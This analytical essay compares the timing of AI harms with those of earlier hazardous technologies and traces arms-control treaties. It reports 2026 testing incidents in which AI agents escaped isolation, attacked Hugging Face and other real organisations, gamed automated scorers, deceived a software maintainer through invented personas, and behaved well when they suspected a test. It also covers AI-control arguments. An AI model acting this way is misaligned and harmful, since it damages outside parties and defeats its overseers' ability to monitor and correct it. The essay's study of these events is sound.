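In April 1979 a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk, now called Yekaterinburg, released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. American and Russian scientists then mapped where the victims had been and found that nearly all had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. The outbreak is a clear case of pre-release risk, because the weapon killed people without anyone deciding to use it. It was not early harm, since armies had been working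 on anthrax for decades by then.

### The first harms from AI

The harms recorded in the public AI Incident Database, by contrast, come mostly from systems that companies had already released. The database opened in 2020 and relies largely on news reports. In 2015 Google's photo service labelled pictures of two Black people as gorillas. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day, after users had taught it to post racist abuse. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams because a face-recognition program had wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. The people harmed in these cases were members of the public, and the harm came through use, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

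An early exception came in March 2018, when a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. The software was driving, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash but kept changing how it classified her. She was neither a customer nor an employee, and no finished product existed, so AI research had already caused an outsider's death eight years before the incidents of 2026.

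Fears about biological weapons had much less support in these years. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the evidence on the language models of the time. In one trial, 45 people planned a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. The groups with a model did not score significantly higher. An OpenAI trial with 100 people had the same result. Both trials tested planning rather than the practical work of making a weapon, and the models were much weaker than today's, so the review is a good guide only to the first versions.

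The table compares the demonstration date with the harm date for several of these technologies.

| Technology | First working version | First serious harm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1895 | 1896, burns to operators and patients | Months |
| Typhoid cultures | 1884 | 1885, infected laboratory workers | About a year |
| Nerve agents | December 1936 | January 1937, their discoverer | Weeks |
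| Atomic bomb | July 1945 | August 1945, Hiroshima | Three weeks |
| Hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | March 1954, Castle Bravo | 16 months |
| AI, counted from the Logic Theorist | 1956 | 2018, Herzberg's death | 62 years |
| AI, counted from the image-recognition contest | 2012 | 2018, Herzberg's death | 6 years |

AI's gap would be shorter if we counted the false arrests and fake videos as serious, or dated each kind of AI separately, but it would still be hard to get below the few weeks it took for tabun. The table also over-represents technologies that went wrong, since nobody has shown that the first gene-splicing experiments of the 1970s made anyone ill, and early work on encryption injured nobody. But AI did not do harm unusually early compared with X-rays, nerve agents or the bomb.

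### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

AI and the other technologies differ less on pre-release risk, mainly because of events in 2026. The largest incident began during training. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training runs that started in May found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, although OpenAI had allowed neither in many of those exercises. The company did not plan to release these models to the public. One team noticed the behaviour in late May, but the people who dealt with a security problem in early July didn't realise how extensive the behaviour was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June and that the staff on call decided to let the evaluation continue.

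In July, OpenAI gave its agents a very hard test of hacking skill. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their written reasoning suggests that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scorer. The scorer didn't make the check they were worried about, so the attack didn't improve their results.

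Hugging Face's first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported unauthorised access to a limited set of its internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models. OpenAI later acknowledged that the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They had also broken into an application belonging to a customer of the company Modal and taken full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI said its customers' data was not affected.

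Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. It did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

The independent evidence has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July. They had to rely on records that OpenAI supplied, which were so numerous that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine how much damage the break-in had done, and the public has only the two companies' accounts of that damage.

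### The British test and Anthropic's reviews

On 28 July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving its own systems. *Incident Report* (AISI, 2026) describes a hacking exercise that AISI had run 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

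By these figures, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five. That rate is less informative because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI says that most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity, and it declines to estimate how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere.

AISI said this was the first time it had seen such autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world "without specific prompting". Nobody had asked Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. By contrast, before GPT-4's release in 2023, outside testers gave that model a lot of help in hiring a freelance worker to pass an online check against bots, and it told the worker that it was a person with poor eyesight.

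Anthropic began reviewing its own records on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, the earliest dating from April, a Claude model broke into the systems of a real organisation. Three organisations were affected. At one, the models took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another incident, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in the roughly one hour before it was removed. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

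In October Anthropic reported milder cases, some of them outside hacking tests. In the best-known case, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising tasks on randomly chosen websites in July when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* quotes the police as calling the two-month delay in finding and reporting the tip "unacceptable". It also describes how Mythos 5 got free access to a state agency's paid data while helping a researcher with everyday work inside the company. Anthropic judged that all these cases had minimal real-world impact, and The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access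 in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* adds that no customer data was involved, as far as the company knew.

METR had argued in January 2025 that models could be dangerous before release. These cases support that argument, although nobody was physically hurt in any of them and they were trivial compared with Sverdlovsk or Bikini.

### Safeguards off, internet on

A sceptic can reply that the testers created the danger themselves. All three sets of hacking tests took place under unusual conditions, but those conditions differed.

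| Tests | Internet access | Safeguards used for released models | Worst known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Off, but agents got around the block | Reduced | Break-in at Hugging Face |
| AISI, July | On deliberately | Misuse filters off | Failed attack on a software project |
| Anthropic, from April | On by mistake | Misuse filters and monitoring off | Break-ins at three organisations |

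The companies say their released products would not have done this. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states in a heading that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe, and Anthropic says its usual safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. If so, we can learn little from the incidents about the risk to an ordinary customer.

These cases are still useful evidence of risk before release. Developers switch safeguards off to learn what a model can do, so a model is least protected while it is in the laboratory. Uber had similarly disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and Herzberg's death still counts as harm from testing. The reply about internet access also fails for OpenAI, because its agents had no permission to go online.

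Anthropic has a better argument about its own incidents, which it considers closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a fault in what the model aims at. It had falsely told the models that everything they could reach was part of a simulation, and they mostly acted as if that were true. Anthropic's view seems fair for much of what happened, but less so for the older model Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that the company it was attacking was real but continued the attack.

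AISI tested a version of this excuse on Mythos 5. The researchers restarted the model partway through the attack with a summary of its work so far, which they had edited to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that the edit did not reduce the rate of attacks. When the researchers asked the model whether the attack would be harmful, it often agreed that it would.

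Anthropic also replayed the incident with other models. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the record, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. All four faced similar conditions, so the conditions alone can't explain the attack. Something about Mythos 5 made it much more likely to attack, although a result from one point in one transcript may not hold elsewhere.

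### Whether it is a difference of kind

Laboratory accidents happened long before AI, but the AI cases may be new in that the system being tested selected the harmful steps itself. In Louis Slotin's fatal 1946 accident at Los Alamos, a plutonium core went supercritical because his hand slipped.

Some earlier hazards came close to acting on their own, because they spread without anyone directing them. In 1957, 26 swarms of African honeybees escaped from a breeding experiment in Brazil. They bred with local bees, and their descendants spread as far as the United States and have killed hundreds of people. In 1988 a Cornell student, Robert Tappan Morris, released an experimental program that copied itself from computer to computer and disabled thousands of them, many more than he had intended. But the bees weren't trying to defeat the beekeepers' precautions, and Morris had written every step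 his program could take.

Nobody at OpenAI wrote the steps that led the agents to Hugging Face. The company closed one of the agents' routes through its systems in early July and rebuilt the service they had been misusing, but by 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and get online. Microbes can also evolve to get past a barrier, but they do so over many generations and without understanding the barrier's purpose.

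In the British case, the agent also tried to deceive people. When somebody publicly questioned the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered returning under a new name. This kind of deception may be uncommon. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI's agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people, though they put great effort into deceiving the automatic scorer.

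Anthropic says it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own in its July cases, which is reassuring about some of the more dramatic predictions. But a system can be a new kind of hazard without having its own goals, as with OpenAI's agents, which were only trying to pass a test.

AI therefore seems to differ from the earlier technologies in how the harm happens, not in how early it comes. Engineers who design a barrier for an AI agent may have to improve it every time the agent improves. None of the earlier technologies compared here required its makers to contain something that could plan. Prisons have always had to allow for inmates who plan, so someone could still call this a difference of degree, although prisons hold people and not a technology.

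### What evidence would settle it

The most basic gap in the evidence is the lack of a reliable count. Anthropic later widened its search to 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. By Anthropic's account, an automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found only four serious incidents, all of which the company already knew about (three from July and one it had found since). That suggests such events are very rare, at least in the form the scan was designed to find. But the company was searching its own records with its own model, and no other developer has published a search on this scale. Sulkin and Pike had to write to thousands of laboratories to learn that two thirds of infections had gone unpublished. METR wants something similar for AI. According to The Decoder's *After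 Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings.

Repeating the tests with the usual safeguards on would provide a second kind of evidence. If the attacks stopped, the sceptics would be right that the setup mostly caused them. Anthropic has tried its new blocking tools on the October cases, and they caught every one, but their designers already knew what those cases looked like. A fairer trial would use behaviour the designers had never seen.

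Whether the hazard differs in kind depends more on how it changes as models improve. Of the three models in Anthropic's July cases, only the newest stopped by itself once it concluded that its target was real, though Anthropic warns against reading much into three isolated incidents. If later models keep stopping, even with safeguards off and an open connection, the 2026 incidents will look like the X-ray burns of 1896, which came from early equipment and which people learned to avoid. If more capable models instead keep escaping test environments that engineers have rebuilt to contain them, the comparison with plutonium and anthrax will be much harder to defend.

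## Whether the danger arrives suddenly or leaves time to learn

An accident can make later work safer if people change their methods afterwards. Los Alamos didn't change its methods enough after Harry Daghlian's death in 1945. After Louis Slotin's death in 1946, the laboratory banned hands-on work with plutonium cores, and its physicists ran the experiments by remote control.

Feedback is information from partial failures that lets people correct their precautions before the worst case happens. With enough feedback, a technology that is dangerous from the start can still become fairly safe, as X-ray machines did. Early risk is much more alarming if the first serious failure could leave no chance to learn from it. AI Impacts found that people usually had more feedback than they had expected, but it didn't examine AI. How much feedback people get depends on how big each advance is and how quickly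 the next one follows.

### How sudden the atomic bomb was

The atomic bomb is the usual example of a sudden advance. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6.2 kilograms of plutonium and released as much energy as 21,000 tonnes of TNT, so each kilogram of plutonium released as much energy as about 3.4 million kilograms of TNT. The best earlier explosives were about 1.7 times as powerful as TNT, which makes plutonium roughly two million times as powerful as those explosives by weight. Chemists had taken about a thousand years to get from gunpowder to those explosives, which were three or four times as powerful.

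But the complete bomb, including its plutonium, weighed about 4.7 tonnes, so it released about 4,500 times as much energy as its own weight of TNT. A single large explosion also wastes much of its energy on the area nearest the centre. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated after the war that 125 bombers carrying 1,200 tons of ordinary bombs could have done about the same damage to Nagasaki. By that estimate, the atomic bomb did about 230 times as much damage as the same weight of ordinary bombs.

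The atomic bomb probably did not make explosive energy suddenly cheaper. The $1.8 billion that Ord gives for the main three years of the American programme paid for about four bombs by the end of August 1945. If each had the force of 20,000 tonnes of TNT, the energy cost about $22,500 per tonne of TNT, while TNT itself cost at most a few hundred dollars per tonne. This overstates the cost of making a bomb, because most of the money went on factories that stayed in use. Gaseous diffusion, the main method of enriching uranium, took 27% of the budget, and Ord notes that 89% of its cost was for building the plant. Later bombs were therefore much cheaper, but the price fell over years.

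| Measure | First atomic bombs compared with ordinary explosives |
|---|---|
| Energy per kilogram of plutonium | About 2 million times better |
| Energy per kilogram of complete bomb | About 4,500 times better than TNT |
| Damage per kilogram of complete bomb | About 230 times better |
| Energy per dollar, including the factories | Very roughly 100 times worse |

Nuclear weapons changed the threat to a city's air defences abruptly, because one bomber could now do as much damage as more than a hundred could before. The danger to civilisation grew more slowly because it depended on the number of bombs. The United States had about 300 in 1950 and more than 18,000 in 1960. Governments had time to learn from several crises as the stockpile grew, although Hiroshima was bombed only three weeks after the first test.

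### What a time horizon measures

AI has no natural unit like the tonne of TNT, so researchers have had to invent measures of its progress. The best known is METR's time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined as the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs a model on the same tasks and, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, fits a logistic curve to the results. One can write such a curve as

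P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. If b is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon. A horizon of ten hours therefore doesn't mean that a model can be trusted with ten-hour jobs, or that it works for ten hours. It may finish in minutes.

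METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which amounts to growth of about ten times a year. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. In METR's original data, covering 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months (METR, 2026), or grew a little more than three times a year.

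The rate of growth is better established than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The human times are least certain for the longest tasks. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

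METR's tasks also favour AI because a computer can check most of the answers, and AI does best on tasks of that kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests that required more judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures but noted that these, too, were mostly about programming and mathematics.

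### Progress inside the companies

AI agents do less well on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That implies a horizon of perhaps three hours on OpenAI's own work, about a ninth of METR's highest figure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses a stricter standard of 80% success and puts the length of tasks at only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after an adjustment in OpenAI's favour. He calculates that extrapolations from benchmarks overstate these lengths by factors of 41 and 33 respectively.

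Naam concludes that AI is improving much more slowly than forecasters think. The evidence for a gap in ability is convincing, but the evidence about speed is more mixed. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours, a higher rate than they had achieved in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could complete with 35% success had therefore more than doubled in seven months. METR's trend would predict nearly two doublings in that time, so ability on real work may be growing more slowly than the trend, but still fairly fast.

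Google DeepMind reported steady progress in October 2026. A heading in the safety report for its new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), states that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research. Some details are in an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). The company combines 92 tests into an index, which rose by 0.118 points a month after April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. This 30% increase in pace was not statistically significant. Argon itself scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

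This can be consistent with METR's findings, because a steadily rising index and an exponentially growing time horizon can describe the same progress. Naam reports that METR's time horizon at 80% success has doubled about once for every five-point rise in Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. A steady rise in such an index means that the horizon has a constant doubling time. If DeepMind's index behaves similarly, DeepMind and METR disagree only about whether the horizon is doubling faster than before.

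That disagreement matters because AI may be speeding up its own development. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, starting from 3.6 months, infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months. Something would stop the process before then, but a smooth trend can become abrupt in this way. A METR investigation, summarised in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the change, but Naam cites economists who found that higher spending explains much of it. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that in November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also credited self-improvement for the company's recent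 gains. His claim is hard to reconcile with the October report, though an executive's interview is weaker evidence than a measured index.

None of these measures shows how much more dangerous a model has become. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no scale on which each unit means the same improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. Researchers can usually tell which of two models is better, but not whether the difference is small or large. For a task such as designing a pathogen, going from never succeeding to succeeding once in a hundred attempts could matter more than any later improvement.

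AI's progress has so far been steep but fairly smooth, without a jump like the one from TNT to plutonium. It may still leave little time to respond. If METR's trend continues, a law that takes two years to pass will apply to models that can handle tasks a hundred times longer than its drafters had in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption, which would give schools and offices more time, but an AI agent in a laboratory can do damage before anyone adopts it.

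### The argument that control must work the first time

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that developers will get no useful second chance. They can safely experiment only on systems too weak to overpower people, but they will eventually have to rely on what they learned when they run a system strong enough to do so. If their methods fail then, nobody will be left to correct them. Tests on weak systems may also mislead them, because a system that would seize power if it could has little reason to try while it is weak, and so may behave just like a system that would never try.

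Paul Christiano, another researcher who works on keeping AI under human control, replied later that month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but argued that people can learn from experiments and failures before it. Weaker systems can already lie, cheat on tests and resist correction, and developers can study why they do so and what stops them.

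The first nuclear reactor shows how people can prepare for a sudden threshold. If each neutron in a reactor leads on average to k new ones, the reaction dies out when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1. Below the threshold, the reactor multiplies neutrons from a steady source by 1/(1 − k), which is ten times when k is 0.9 and a hundred times when it is 0.99. Enrico Fermi's team built their reactor layer by layer in Chicago in 1942, counting neutrons and using the counts to work out in advance which layer would take it past the threshold. The reactor worked the first time, which was essential because it stood in the middle of a city.

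Fermi's success partly supports Christiano's view. Fermi had a theory that connected his measurements below the threshold with what would happen above it. AI developers have no such theory and don't know where the threshold is, so they have to assume that methods that work on today's models will work on much more capable ones.

### What tests of weaker models can teach

The incidents of 2026 gave developers plenty of feedback, and one of Anthropic's tests suggests that they have used it. The company put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosed computer environment) and counted how often they used passwords or files from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1% a few months later. If Yudkowsky is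 right, failures should get harder to correct as models improve, but the opposite seems to have happened here.

Mythos 5.2 may have detected that it was being tested. Its outputs expressed suspicion of a test more often than those of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that in 96% of cases a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

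Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and suspects one 96% of the time. Testers would then see bad behaviour in at most 4% of cases, even if the model misbehaved every time it did not suspect a test. An observed rate of 3.1% would mean that it misbehaved in 78% of those unsuspected cases. This rough estimate is a worst case and almost certainly too pessimistic, because the 96% and 3.1% figures come from different tests, and a model may consider that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it.

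There is also some evidence against the worst case. Another recent model, Opus 5.5, voiced suspicion less often than Mythos 5.2, yet it used outside passwords or files in 3.3% of scenarios. If suspicion were the main cause of good behaviour, Opus 5.5 should have done noticeably worse. When AISI told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person, the rate of attacks didn't fall, so that model's conduct didn't seem to depend much on whether it thought the harm was real. The improvement in Mythos 5.2 is probably partly genuine, but nobody can say how much of it is.

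Google faces the same problem. Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Argon notices tests much more often than its predecessors, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results. In one case Argon considered hijacking a compiler, a program that turns code into working software, but decided against it because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". A model that behaves well for this reason might act differently if it expected no one to find out.

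Christiano's reply therefore holds for failures that a model doesn't hide. Developers have learned from those, as engineers did from burns and criticality accidents. The reply is weaker for the failures that worry Yudkowsky most, because a more capable model is better at recognising when it is being tested. Earlier technologies didn't have this problem, since a material like plutonium behaves the same whether or not anyone is measuring it.

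### Acting before the evidence is complete

Governments and companies have to decide what to do while all this remains uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but society may suffer serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, except that a technology can improve faster than evidence about it accumulates even if the technology remains easy to change.

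Their report doesn't recommend a policy, but several companies have shown one way to act without complete evidence. In 2025, they added safeguards when they couldn't rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic, for example, applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 that May without having established that the model needed them, whereas a regulator who wanted proof of harm would have waited.

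This was sensible because an unnecessary filter inconveniences some biologists until the company removes it, while a missing one could contribute to an epidemic. The same reasoning doesn't justify every precaution. Stopping the development of new models would have far greater downsides than a filter, so justifying it would require a higher probability of disaster or a worse disaster.

"Cannot rule out" is also a standard that every new model may soon fail. In October 2026, Google wrote in a report quoted by Mowshowitz that it couldn't rule out that Argon, without protections, was approaching Google's thresholds for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, or its threshold for evading human oversight. Google added mitigations and released the model. If every model fails the test, it no longer helps anyone decide which models need more than the usual safeguards.

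Better tests would help, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Twelve companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, but most such measures are voluntary. Less informative tests strengthen the case for precaution, but they also raise the risk of choosing the wrong precautions, since the same tests are supposed to show which ones work.

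### Predicting the next model

Companies could narrow the dispute over speed fairly easily by running the same tests on their internal models and publishing the results every month, including success rates on real work, as OpenAI has begun to do. Naam criticises Anthropic for making METR redact the most compelling evidence of its acceleration. Anthropic says that publishing this evidence could help other developers speed up, but an independent body could compare figures from several companies in confidence. If the doubling time kept shrinking on real research as well as on benchmarks, that would be strong evidence that the time to learn is running out.

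Testing whether lessons from weak models apply to strong ones is harder. Before training a new model, developers could predict how often it will break particular rules and which safeguards will prevent this. Outside researchers could then compare the predictions with test results and with records of ordinary use, where the model is less likely to detect signs of a test. If the predictions held through several generations of models and large gains in ability, people would have some reason to trust them a little further ahead. A surprise like the Castle Bravo test, where the designers underestimated the yield by a factor of three, would be a reason to slow down.

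A long run of accurate predictions wouldn't refute Yudkowsky, because it would come from models too weak to take over. But it would make his position less plausible, because he would have to explain why methods that had worked through so many advances should fail at the next one. His best answer is that a capable model would behave well until it no longer had to, and researchers can't test that by watching its behaviour alone. They would need a way to read a model's aims from its internal workings, reliable enough to reveal a hidden aim they had deliberately trained into a test model.

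## When treaties on nuclear, chemical, biological and AI weapons came

Delegates at The Hague in 1899 considered banning poison-gas shells before anyone had made one that worked. The American delegate, naval officer Alfred Mahan, refused to join the ban. He argued that the delegates would be voting in ignorance, since nobody yet knew whether gas would win battles or cause needless suffering. He also thought it illogical to worry about choking soldiers with gas when navies could torpedo a ship at midnight and drown hundreds of sailors. Most of the other powers adopted the ban.

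Governments have since made treaties on biological and nuclear weapons as well, and have begun to discuss one on weapons that use AI. For each treaty, the table shows the number of calendar years between the weapon's first use in war and the treaty taking effect.

| Treaty | In force | First use in war | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration on asphyxiating gases | 1900 | 1915, chlorine at Ypres | 15 years before use |
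| Geneva Protocol, on gas | 1928 | 1915, chlorine at Ypres | 13 years after |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | 1915, chlorine at Ypres | 82 years after |
| Geneva Protocol, on germs | 1928 | 1940, plague in China | 12 years before use |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | 1940, plague in China | 35 years after |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | 1945, Hiroshima | 18 years after |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 | 1945, Hiroshima | 25 years after |
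| Autonomous weapons: none yet | – | 2020, reported in Libya | More than 6 years and still running |

Some of these dates depend on definitions. German agents infected horses and mules with anthrax and glanders during the First World War. If that sabotage counts as first use, the ban on germ warfare came 13 years after first use rather than 12 years before it. National laws can come much sooner than treaties. The US Atomic Energy Act put American nuclear material under government ownership within a year of Hiroshima.

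### Chemical weapons

The 1899 gas declaration had many gaps. In the text held by the ICRC, the parties gave up "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". They could still release gas in other ways, or fire shells that combined gas with something else. The declaration covered only wars between the parties, and it stopped applying once a non-party joined the war. *Early Regulation of Chemical Weapons* counts 27 signatories, but a diplomatic note in the British government's treaty archive, FCDO (1907), shows that Britain joined only in August 1907.

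German forces used the first two of these gaps. In October 1914 they fired shrapnel shells containing so little irritant that the troops under fire apparently didn't notice it. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, they opened nearly 6,000 cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tonnes of chlorine over French and Algerian trenches. A cylinder isn't a projectile, so German officials could claim they had complied with the declaration's wording. The chlorine came from Germany's dye industry, which already made it in bulk for civilian use. Britain also released chlorine that September. Any legal force the declaration still had ended under its own terms in April 1917, when the United States, which had never accepted it, entered the war.

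The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the gaps about shells and cylinders by banning all use of poison gas in war. It was part of the laws of war and banned only use, so countries could still acquire and store chemical weapons (Zanders, 2025, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*). Britain reserved the right to ignore it if an enemy broke it first (*Primary Documents*), and other countries made similar reservations. American diplomats had pressed for limits on gas at the conference, but according to the treaty record in *Geneva Protocol 1925*, the United States did not ratify it until 1975.

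With those reservations, the Protocol amounted to a promise not to use gas first, and its success depended on whether the other side could retaliate in kind. Italy gassed Ethiopian troops and villagers in 1935 and 1936, although both countries were parties to the Protocol. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China. Iraq was also a party when it attacked Iran with mustard gas and tabun in the 1980s. None of the victims had comparable weapons at the start. In Europe during the Second World War, both sides had huge stocks of gas, and neither used them in battle. Hitler's advisers feared retaliation, and one of them, the chemist Otto Ambros, mistakenly told him in 1943 that the Allies could probably make nerve agents too.

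The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force from 1997, bans the weapons themselves. Members must declare their stocks and factories, and inspectors from an international organisation in The Hague watch the destruction and visit civilian chemical plants. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. Zanders credits the Geneva Protocol with preparing the way for the convention by making chemical warfare illegitimate. That is plausible, but the convention also depended on the end of the Cold War, after which Washington and Moscow no longer wanted their ageing stocks, and on a chemical industry willing to accept inspections. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, but inspectors later found that its air force had used sarin again in 2017.

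### Biological weapons

Delegates added germ warfare to the Geneva Protocol almost as an afterthought, at Poland's suggestion. Hardly anyone had tried it, so they gave up very little by agreeing to ban it. The ban may have drawn attention to germ weapons. Shirō Ishii, the army doctor who built Japan's germ-warfare programme in the 1930s, reportedly argued that a weapon worth banning must be worth having. In October 1940, Japanese aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas on the Chinese city of Ningbo, starting an outbreak that killed about a hundred people. Japan had not ratified the Protocol, and ratifying it would not have made Ishii's laboratories illegal.

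The next ban followed President Richard Nixon's decision in November 1969 to end the American biological weapons programme unilaterally. His advisers thought biological weapons were too slow and unpredictable to be much use in battle, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter attack. They also saw that a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mostly benefit poorer countries. Having given up the weapons, the United States had little to lose from a treaty, and Soviet diplomats soon stopped insisting that one treaty cover both chemical and biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975.

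The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, making and storing biological weapons, but it does not provide for inspectors. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation of itself. Soviet negotiators had long refused inspections on their territory, and Western governments did not insist on them because they thought biological weapons were hardly worth breaking the treaty for.

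Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that hid an enormous weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in Soviet germ warfare. The anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk in 1979 gave outsiders some evidence of the programme, but Western governments learned its scale only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989. From 1995 to 2001, diplomats drafted a system of inspections for the treaty. The United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of honest companies. The objection had some merit, because a tank that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax.

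### Nuclear weapons: two plans that failed

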